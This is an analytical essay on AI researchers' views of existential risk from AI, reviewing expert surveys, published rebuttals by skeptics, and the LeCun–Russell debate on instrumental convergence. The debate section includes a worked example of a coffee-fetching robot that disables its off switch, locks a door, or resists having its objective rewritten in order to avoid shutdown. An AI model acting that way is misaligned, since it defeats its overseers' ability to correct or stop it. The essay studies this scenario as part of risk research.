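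AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports 37 interviewees, 20 of whom gave all three dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most of the 37 seem to have found extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer put it below 1%, and Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." But Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some.

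The early dates partly reflect who replied. Of the 27 people whose forecasts were detailed enough for AI Impacts to classify, ten worked on AGI, and people who do tend to be optimistic about it. Neither AI Impacts nor Gyrodiot gives the number of people Kruel wrote to, so the response rate is unknown.

The written replies are more useful than the medians because they include reasons. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had long wondered about the same questions and was "surprised that people are not more concerned about such things", but he added that "right now the problems with AI seem so difficult that I'm not worried". Hector Levesque, who studied how to represent knowledge in computers, thought awareness of the risk was low because the technology was "well behind what was predicted in the past". Both men gave the state of the technology as their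 reason, as the simplest alternative to the herding explanation would predict.

Nilsson, who had complained about the field's fear for its respectability, gave even odds that AI could do about 80% of human jobs by 2050, and a 90% chance that a human-level system could make itself vastly superhuman within five years. Yet he put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 0.01%, while still thinking that awareness of the risk was too low. An expert's forecast of when AGI would arrive therefore did not show how dangerous that expert thought it would be.

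Some of the interviewees knew more about the subject than the herding charge suggests. In the comments on *QA with experts on risks from AI 3*, Kruel said that many were already familiar with the idea of making AI safe. One was surprised that none of the questions mentioned paperclips, after the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to do so. Kruel did not say how many of these people worked on AGI, and they could have known the example without having examined the argument.

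### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a more systematic survey in 2012 and 2013. They suspected that the phrase "human-level intelligence" would put people off, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents, who answered anonymously, gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a system existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The survey then asked them to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

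| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
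| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. Slate Star Codex complained that the survey oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences". This matters much more for the estimates of danger than for the dates, since the most-cited authors predicted dates only about ten years later than the AGI enthusiasts did. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but the most-cited authors put the chance at about one in five.

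Even so, 8% for an existential catastrophe is far from a dismissal. It is higher than Carlsmith's first estimate of about 5%, although the two estimates are for different questions. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that the technology would arrive, and they set no deadline. The average also doesn't show how opinion was spread. If two of the 29 authors had been certain of catastrophe and the other 27 had given it about 1%, the average would still have been 8%.

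Seventy-one of the 100 most-cited authors did not reply, and people who thought the subject silly may have been the least willing to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, 17 of them from the most-cited group. Only three did, two of them from that group. Those two expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, but two replies are very weak evidence. If all 71 missing authors had answered and given existential catastrophe no chance, the average for all 100 would have been about 2%.

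Other problems concern the questions. Tom Ziemke, a respondent who doubted that high-level machine intelligence was possible, objected in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* that the survey forced doubters to assume it would exist. About 18% of respondents ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to it, but only 4% answered "never" when asked when the chance of its existing would reach 50%. Some people must have skipped a question, misread one or contradicted themselves.

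Different wording could also produce very different forecasts. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, attended by many prominent AI researchers, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and 41% said it would never happen. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most jobs, which is less demanding than simulating every aspect of intelligence, so the Dartmouth voters did not necessarily disagree with their respondents.

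Respondents could add comments and sign them. Selman found recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning", while the roboticist Wolfram Burgard had no fears. Stephen Muggleton thought the fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films", which doesn't address whether the fear is justified. Dietterich, by contrast, had evidently thought about the problem for himself. He questioned a premise of the argument for AI risk, because he saw no clear incentive to build high-level machine intelligence with broad powers to act. He thought the chief danger was that such systems might manipulate people into acting for them, but this would require systems with different owners to collude, and he doubted they would.

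Kruel published his interviewees' names, while Müller and Bostrom promised anonymity. Comparing their results gives a crude test of whether researchers said the same things in private as in public. Most of Kruel's interviewees put the chance of extinction near zero or called it implausible, while the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. Reputational herding would produce a gap in that direction. But the respondents differed, and so did the questions, since "existential catastrophe" can include disasters that leave survivors. A proper test would have put the same question to similar people, naming some and keeping others anonymous.

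### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

By 2016 Bostrom was well known among AI researchers, but not always welcome. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Bostrom's talk at that year's AAAI conference in Phoenix led several people to complain on social media that the invitation gave him credibility he did not deserve. Such complaints about status could discourage others from taking up the subject. On a panel afterward, Etzioni drew supportive laughs by saying that the talk had been blissfully devoid of data, although he quickly added that this was inherent in the problem. Dietterich, then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

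Conitzer was an AI researcher at Duke University with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. He blamed the field's reluctance partly on the AI winters, after which researchers avoided anything that looked like hype. But he also thought researchers generally believed that several components needed for anything like Bostrom's superintelligence were still missing. His account therefore supports both the herding charge and the simplest alternative explanation, that researchers had technical reasons for their doubts.

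A few weeks later, in early March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant and sustained contributions to AI. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every area, from science to social skills, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

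In September, MIT Technology Review published the results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". In the article, which Woord's *The Era of AI* reproduces, Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He named Hinton, Brooks, Norvig and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, among the 44 who had identified themselves, but did not say how any of them had answered.

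Etzioni reasonably complained that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, had combined several surveys without giving response rates or the wording of the questions, and had relied on people reached through a conference and an association in Greece. Müller and Bostrom supplied the missing details in their paper. Etzioni did not mention that they had also surveyed the 100 most-cited authors, the group most like the fellows he surveyed.

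Etzioni also had evidence that AGI was distant, which bears on the first premise of the argument for AI risk. His institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test. Carmichael (2016) reports in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that 8,000 teams competed and none scored above 60%. Etzioni told Carmichael that success at narrow tasks such as Go did not carry over to a broad range of tasks.

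In the same interview, however, Etzioni called malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, and in the article he listed the potential risk of superintelligence among many valid concerns about AI. The headline therefore went further than both his opinion and his evidence. By 2019 AI Impacts was citing the article under a milder headline, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think".

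### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. Their simplest objection was that he had asked the fellows only about dates, not whether AI threatened humanity, and then treated a distant date as a denial of danger. That inference was wrong for at least one respondent, Russell himself, who had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom, too, thought the median dates in his own surveys gave too little weight to late arrival.

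Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two sets of results were compatible. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for even odds of high-level machine intelligence, and a median 50% chance that superintelligence would follow within another 30 years. Together, these figures suggest superintelligence around 2080. That is more than 60 years after Etzioni's poll, so a respondent with those expectations would have chosen "more than 25 years" in it.

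Etzioni's format also hid respondents' uncertainty. Suppose a fellow saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 20% chance that it would then be catastrophic. That implies a 6% chance of catastrophe within 25 years. But because she thought a later date more likely, she would have ticked the same box as someone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000.

The "never" answers are harder to reconcile with Bostrom's case, and Dafoe and Russell said little about them. They remarked that Etzioni could have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. The other answers roughly imply that, but 20 of the 80 fellows thought superintelligent AI would never happen. Those 20 rejected something close to the first premise of the argument for AI risk, although some may have thought that machines could equal people without far surpassing them. Neither article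 gives the fellows' reasons.

Dafoe and Russell preferred the survey of the most-cited authors, in which more than half of the 29 respondents (at least 15 people) gave a 15% or greater chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. However, that figure includes outcomes that were only "on balance bad", and not everyone who expected harm was thinking of extinction. One anonymous respondent to Müller and Bostrom feared a society in which a few super-rich owners of the technology left the majority with very little.

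Dafoe and Russell had opened their reply with a different objection, that Etzioni had not addressed the argument of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone's ability to predict one. He argued that a superintelligent system might have arbitrarily bad effects and that people should begin working on the problem well in advance. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the worst effects of climate change are more than 25 years away, and nobody ignores it for that reason.

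Etzioni's best answer would have been that early work is wasted when nobody knows what future systems will look like. Whether that is right depends on how long preparation takes. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) had already given a later forecast for high-level machine intelligence than AI scientists tended to give. It called for research to start anyway, on the grounds that the work would need several decades. If the research takes 30 years and superintelligence is certain to be 60 years away, people can wait. But the most-cited authors had given a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and anyone who took that chance seriously had less reason to wait.

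### Speaking for the experts

Coverage of Etzioni's survey could easily mislead readers who did not look at his question. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* answered its title with "Not much" and reported that 92% of those surveyed thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. That phrase was Etzioni's interpretation of two answer options, and the fellows had not used it themselves. Like the *Popular Science* article that Russell criticized, such reports could lead researchers to overestimate how dismissive their colleagues were.

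The concerned side exaggerated too. Müller and Bostrom concluded that "the experts" thought superintelligence was likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, although most of their respondents came from conferences they had helped to run. Dafoe and Russell's reply has also circulated under the headline "Yes, the Experts Are Worried about the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", which overstates the agreement found in any of the polls. Most of the experts polled thought superintelligence was at least decades away, but there was no similar agreement that it would be safe.

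In his response, published on November 2, 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that claims about AI risk should be judged by data, and that this had been the point of his article. His only answer to their objection that his data were about something else was that the three differed on many details and that "time will tell".

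Some readers concerned about AI risk tried to explain Etzioni's skepticism without answering his arguments. When he made a similar case in December 2014, a commenter on the forum post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* wrote that it "must be motivated cognition". But the post mentioned that Etzioni had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994. Although that paper was not about AGI, Etzioni was already familiar with the idea that AI systems could cause harm.

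Etzioni later wrote another article for MIT Technology Review, "How to know if AI is about to destroy civilization". According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he proposed watching for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that could formulate their own learning problems, and success on limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. Yudkowsky had argued that no such alarm would ever persuade the field. Etzioni named his signs in advance, so others could check whether his skepticism followed the evidence. Someone who had merely copied his colleagues would have had less reason to do this.

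## Published rebuttals by machine learning researchers, 2014 to 2019

Etzioni's poll collected dates without reasons, but other skeptics published theirs. Seven well-known pieces can be used to test the claim that skeptics never engaged with the argument for AI risk. A piece counts as engaging if it addresses at least one of the argument's four premises as its defenders stated it: (1) AGI is feasible within a relevant time, (2) its goals may differ from the intended ones, (3) agents with a wide range of goals would seek power as a means to them, and (4) people may fail to correct such a system in time.

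### Too far off to worry about

In November 2014, after several famous people outside the field had warned about AI, Brooks wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Deep learning could pick out pictures of cats, he said, but it could not grasp that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company, cleans houses without knowing that houses or people exist. He didn't expect faster computers alone to give machines that kind of understanding. People had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, he noted, and that took new mathematics more than computing power.

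This is a detailed case against premise 1 by someone who had built such machines. Its weak point is the forecast of centuries. Brooks called the time scale "a completely open question" and cited Armstrong and Sotala's study as evidence that forecasters just guess, so his own estimate is also a guess. He also assumed that a dangerous AI would have to be malevolent, as in the films and news stories he was answering, but the argument for AI risk doesn't require malevolence.

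In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It was the most quoted comparison of the period. Ng said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. Between the interview and that conference, he discussed AI's future with LeCun and Legg at a machine learning conference, where he used Alpha Centauri instead of Mars, the Future of Life Institute reported.

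Ng did have a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, so he inferred that people learn by a very different method that nobody had yet discovered. But when the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, he gave no estimate and said he did not know whether dangerous AI was hundreds or thousands of years away.

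Russell repeated the point he and Dafoe had made to Etzioni, that a danger decades away can still need work now. He also thought Ng's comparison was misleading because nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Neither reply addresses Ng's other claim, that he could see no useful work to do yet. The best answer to that was the research the Future of Life Institute began to fund a few months later, although much of it concerned nearer problems.

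*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, offered the least argument of the seven pieces. It found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind" and noted that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intent of their own. That is a reasonable answer to premise 1 for a panel looking only as far as 2030. The panel went much further when it said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, a remark Russell attributed to tribalism. He asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

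Russell also said that serious AI researchers had never before publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. But six months earlier, a quarter of the fellows in Etzioni's anonymous poll had answered "never" about superintelligence. The panel may just have recorded an opinion already common in the field. The report was 28,000 words long, according to GeekWire, which left room for a brief argument for that opinion.

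### Limits on runaway intelligence

Dietterich and Horvitz, who had both served on the 2009 AAAI panel, took the opposing case more seriously. They first wrote a blog post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), and that October published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, which cites both *Superintelligence* and Good's 1965 paper. They wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Computational complexity is how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each improvement in a system's design is much harder to find than the last, self-improvement will slow down.

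That sentence is the closest thing in print to the rationale the AAAI panel had promised six years before. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had studied the matter formally and that self-design might still bring significant jumps in ability. The strongest reply is that human brains face the same limits. No computer can work out perfect play in Go, but in 2017 AlphaGo Zero went from knowing only the rules to far surpassing human players in three days. An AI could likewise be much more capable than people while remaining well within the limits of complexity.

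Dietterich and Horvitz also discussed premise 2, which they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour, and they described many stories of out-of-control superintelligence as variations of this problem. They proposed building systems that work out what people intend, ask when unsure, and remain open to feedback. Russell was proposing something similar by 2019. They put near-term problems first, but they wanted computer scientists, even those who thought the danger tiny and remote, to keep studying loss of control. They disagreed with concerned researchers mostly about how likely the danger was and which problems should come first.

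The most ambitious rebuttal was a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky responded almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He called the essay "mostly on-point", a notable concession given that he thought most of the field had not considered the question.

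Chollet first denied that there is any such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with a coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 151/227, or about 67%. Someone using it needs no prior knowledge of the coin and will soon predict well whichever way the coin is biased. The rule would be useless if every sequence of flips were equally likely, but in such a world nobody could learn anything. The real world has patterns, and some methods find many more of them than others.

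Chollet's second point was that intelligence depends on its surroundings. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have achieved little. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly alike, so one can infer little from their differences about what a very different mind could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee does not build rockets, but one could not infer from this that humans never would.

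In the third point, which is the hardest to dismiss, Chollet observed that science already produces better instruments and computers for its own use, but claimed that it had still advanced only linearly because bottlenecks appear elsewhere. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, but broadly agreed about recent science. He attributed its slowness to human bureaucracies, which a single AI would not have. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted Chollet's view that intelligence alone rarely gives individuals great influence. But he thought scientific progress was accelerating, and saw "a nontrivial chance" of a technology that might eventually destroy humanity.

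If Chollet was right, people would have more time to notice and correct a dangerous system, which weakens premise 4. His argument matters less for premises 2 and 3, since an AI that improves slowly can still have the wrong goals.

### Motives and values

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They cited orangutans, which are highly intelligent but mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate without clear dominance hierarchies. Because AI systems did not evolve, they need not have a survival instinct, and LeCun and Zador concluded that "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it".

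Concerned researchers would have agreed with that last claim. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But under premise 3, a system would protect itself as a means to its goal, even without an instinct to do so, and LeCun and Zador do not mention this. Of the seven rebuttals, theirs is the clearest case of skeptics answering an argument that the main proponents of AI risk were not making.

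Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, answered Russell and Bostrom by name in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She took up Russell's example of a climate control system that decides to restore carbon dioxide levels by eliminating people, and objected that this machine supposedly has far better general wisdom than any human yet lacks common sense. She saw human intelligence as one integrated system that cannot easily be separated from emotions, desires and social judgment. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would also develop its goals by living in human society, and that its values would restrain it. She expected that building such machines would take many decades, if not centuries.

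This addresses premise 2 directly. Mitchell said, "I can't prove it, but I believe" that general intelligence cannot exist without its apparent shortcomings. The strongest reply is that understanding people's values is different from sharing them. Russell had already made this point to Brooks, who thought a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell answered that the program may well understand those problems, but if its goal leaves them out, understanding them gives it no reason to stop. He compared it to a self-driving car, which does not begin to refuse certain addresses as it becomes a better driver. But a car receives its destination from outside, and Mitchell claimed that general intelligence could not arise in a machine whose goals people insert that way. Neither Russell nor Mitchell had a generally intelligent machine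 on which to test their claims.

| Piece | Premise addressed | Main reason | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2014 | 1 | Machines lack understanding and intent, which may take centuries to build | He also held that nobody can forecast the date |
| Ng, 2015 | 1 | Human-level AI needs unknown methods, so work on its dangers is premature | Preparation may take decades, and the date is uncertain |
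| Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | 1, 2 and 4 | Complexity limits self-improvement, and systems can ask what people mean | AI could surpass people without breaking those limits |
| Stone and colleagues, 2016 | 1 | No machine yet has long-term goals of its own | This covers only the near future |
| Chollet, 2017 | 1 and 4 | Intelligence depends on its environment, and bottlenecks slow its growth | Humans far outdid chimpanzees, and slow growth does not fix wrong goals |
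| LeCun and Zador, 2019 | 3, but not as stated | The drive to dominate came from evolution | Survival is useful for almost any goal |
| Mitchell, 2019 | 1 and 2 | General intelligence brings common sense and values | A system can understand values without sharing them |

Five of the seven rebuttals give reasons against at least one premise as its defenders stated it. The Stanford panel denied premise 1 with little argument, and LeCun and Zador missed premise 3. The claim that skeptics ignored the arguments is therefore mostly wrong about these authors. Their reasons also vary, which is some evidence against copying, since people who took their opinion from one another might be expected to repeat the same case. However, people who adopt a conclusion for social reasons can each find their own justification afterward.

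The researchers who wrote rebuttals were also unrepresentative, because they had probably thought about superintelligence longer than colleagues who had only heard that the subject was silly. The seven pieces therefore provide little evidence about the thousands of researchers who dismissed AI risk without writing anything.

### The coffee-fetching robot

When LeCun shared the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds objected that LeCun had never directly addressed instrumental convergence. Russell, Zador, Bengio and others joined in. A LessWrong user preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

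Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the person first. He said the robot would do so no matter how small the chance of being switched off, and that this involved "no built-in survival instinct" or hatred.

Suppose that the robot's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that it will be switched off with probability *p* if it leaves the off switch alone, and that disabling the switch reduces its reward by *c*. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected reward of 1 − *p*. Disabling it guarantees success and gives 1 − *c*, so the robot disables the switch whenever *c* is less than *p*. If *p* is 2% and *c* is 0.01, disabling the switch yields 0.99 and leaving it alone yields 0.98. Russell had in effect set *c* to zero, so any positive *p* was enough to make the robot disable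 the switch.

Zador's main objection was about *c*. A robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them, so violence would rarely be its best option. He added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Zador's first point holds for weak robots, for which resistance is risky. But a more capable robot can presumably find ways to resist with less risk, so *c* should fall as AI improves.

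Zador also compared the murderous robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but an unlikely choice. Some later philosophers have further supported this kind of doubt. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state may seek power without destroying every rival, because it may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. They consider the exact strength of instrumental convergence to be still under investigation.

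### Built-in objectives and correction by trial

LeCun said he fully understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared this to building a car without brakes. He also said the robot would stop trying to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee.

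In the arithmetic above, a safeguard is a penalty *h* for disabling the switch. The robot then disables it only if *c* + *h* is less than *p*, and since *p* cannot exceed 1, a penalty of 1 rules this out. LeCun was right that the simple version of the problem has a simple solution. But the penalty covers only the actions the designers thought of. If the robot can also avoid being switched off by locking the kitchen door, and nobody has penalized that, it will lock the door whenever doing so reduces its reward by less than *p*. Richard Mallah, another participant, made the general point that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

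LeCun proposed correcting objectives as problems emerge. Early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and engineers learned from these failures. Societies govern people and corporations with laws and revise them when they find loopholes. LeCun argued that machines should be easier to manage than people or corporations because their objectives can be modified directly. He wanted part of each machine's objective to be trainable so that handlers could teach it to behave. If all this failed, he argued, a second AI built only to stop the first would win, because specialized machines beat general ones.

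LeCun gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because a large company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, which LeCun thought only stupid people would do. LeCun found the story unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and changed course. The case shows that competent people choose bad objectives and that they can correct them when the system does not resist.

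The coffee robot was meant to illustrate whether a more capable system would resist correction. A robot that values only coffee has nearly as much reason to stop people from rewriting its objective as from switching it off, since in either case the coffee may not arrive. Correction by trial works while the system is too weak to interfere, or if its designers have found a way to make it accept correction. LeCun replied in part that no existing system worked like this. He said people trained AI systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without pursuing the objective any further. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". This reply appeals to premise 1. Russell answered that nobody needs to know how a future system will better achieve its objective to see that a wrong objective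 would be a problem.

Bengio acted mostly as a mediator. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving value misalignment, whereas Russell would not risk humanity's survival even at those odds. He agreed that people would have more control over machines than over one another, but thought it hard to rule out systems that could foil attempts to set their objectives. He favored more research.

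By the end, the debate had moved from premise 3 to premise 4. LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when harm appears. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was badly designed, impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity. In the last reply of the preserved thread, Bengio wrote that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react.

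Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that he didn't think people had significantly changed their minds. He thought they should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given one's beliefs about the real world and the objectives an AI might have. The debate did reveal that LeCun had answers to instrumental convergence, which he and Zador had left out of the article that started it, a short piece for a general audience. A reader who judged him by the article alone would have wrongly concluded that he did not know the argument.

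### An argument that had changed

Some skeptics may have missed the current argument for AI risk because it had changed. Adamczewski, who did this work at the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities. Bostrom needed the jump to explain how one system could overpower all others and why people could not solve alignment by trial and error. Later writers such as Paul Christiano and Grace dropped that assumption and argued that even if AI improved gradually, human values could slowly lose their influence as misaligned systems spread through the economy. Others worried about misuse or war between great powers, which do not depend on misalignment. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's.

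Richard Ngo had a similar impression after a conference in January 2019. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), he counted at least six distinct arguments and noted that a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. He thought the shift would not count against the case for AI safety if it was only a change of emphasis, but would be weak evidence against it under the other explanations he considered.

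This is a good defense of Chollet, and of Dietterich and Horvitz on the intelligence explosion. They argued against the idea of a sudden jump, which was central to the most detailed version of the argument then in print. It also makes LeCun's faith in trial and error look more reasonable. One reader of Adamczewski's summary observed that if AI improves gradually, it is unclear why people could not fix misalignment while the systems are still weak. But the reader was not fully reassured, because an early flaw might be obvious but hard to fix, and people might keep using a flawed system that was still useful.

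The defense has limits. Another reader thought that many people who worried about a sudden jump considered it unlikely but still worth preparing for, so arguing that it was improbable would not have answered them. The shift also does not excuse the omission of instrumental convergence from LeCun and Zador's article. Instrumental convergence had been part of the argument for AI risk since Omohundro's 2008 paper, and Russell's version does not require a jump.

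### What less prominent researchers said

The survey that produced the forecasts of 44 and 121 years also asked some machine learning researchers how far concerns about AI risk were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and what the most important misunderstandings were. Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 people who answered the multiple-choice part said misunderstandings were largely to blame, and that 74 of the 118 added a written explanation.

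She thought the first three categories she listed expressed essentially one view. In this view, AI looks impressive because the public sees the few things it does well, but it often fails at slight variations on them, people have to specify its tasks very precisely, and nobody knows how to make it general. In her paraphrase, building a system that could "live a successful life as a rat" seemed wildly ambitious, let alone one with human abilities. This is close to what Brooks and Ng had published, so the well-known skeptics seem to have been typical on premise 1. Other respondents mentioned unemployment, surprising events, or the idea of AI ruling over people or fighting them, which is closer to what LeCun and Zador wrote about.

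These answers support the simplest alternative to herding, which is that researchers doubted AI risk because they saw what their systems failed to do. But the question didn't specify whose concerns it was about. As Grace said, it covered both Russell's worries about badly specified objectives and reporters' worries about killer robots. Someone who wrote that the public overrates current AI may never have heard of instrumental convergence, or may have known it well and thought the public's mistake more important.

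Grace tentatively concluded from the technical criticism that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. She also suspected that the respondents had misjudged the people they disagreed with. She had what she called a weak impression that AI researchers often assume nobody should worry about a danger decades before it is likely to arrive, and so think that people who are worried expect dangerous AI much sooner than they actually do.

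## The 2022 survey of what language researchers believed and thought others believed

Grace suspected that AI researchers misjudged the people who worried about AI risk. In pluralistic ignorance, researchers instead misjudge one another. Detecting it requires asking the same people what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked both questions of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, is the most direct test of pluralistic ignorance about AGI from before 2023.

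They took the idea from a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had suggested that a field's received wisdom may reflect only "what most people think most people think".

### How the survey worked

In May and June 2022, respondents read 32 statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option, but could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to say. After each group of statements, they guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each statement in it, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues treated each range as its midpoint and averaged the guesses. Respondents were anonymous unless they chose to identify themselves, so they should have worried less about their reputations than they would at a conference.

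The survey targeted active authors, defined as people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's leading society. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in this group. The group had 6,323 members, so the results come from about 5% of them.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that these 327 people were not a representative sample. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members. Only 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. Academics, senior researchers and people in the organizers' networks probably replied more often than others.

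### Opinions and guesses

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
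| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |

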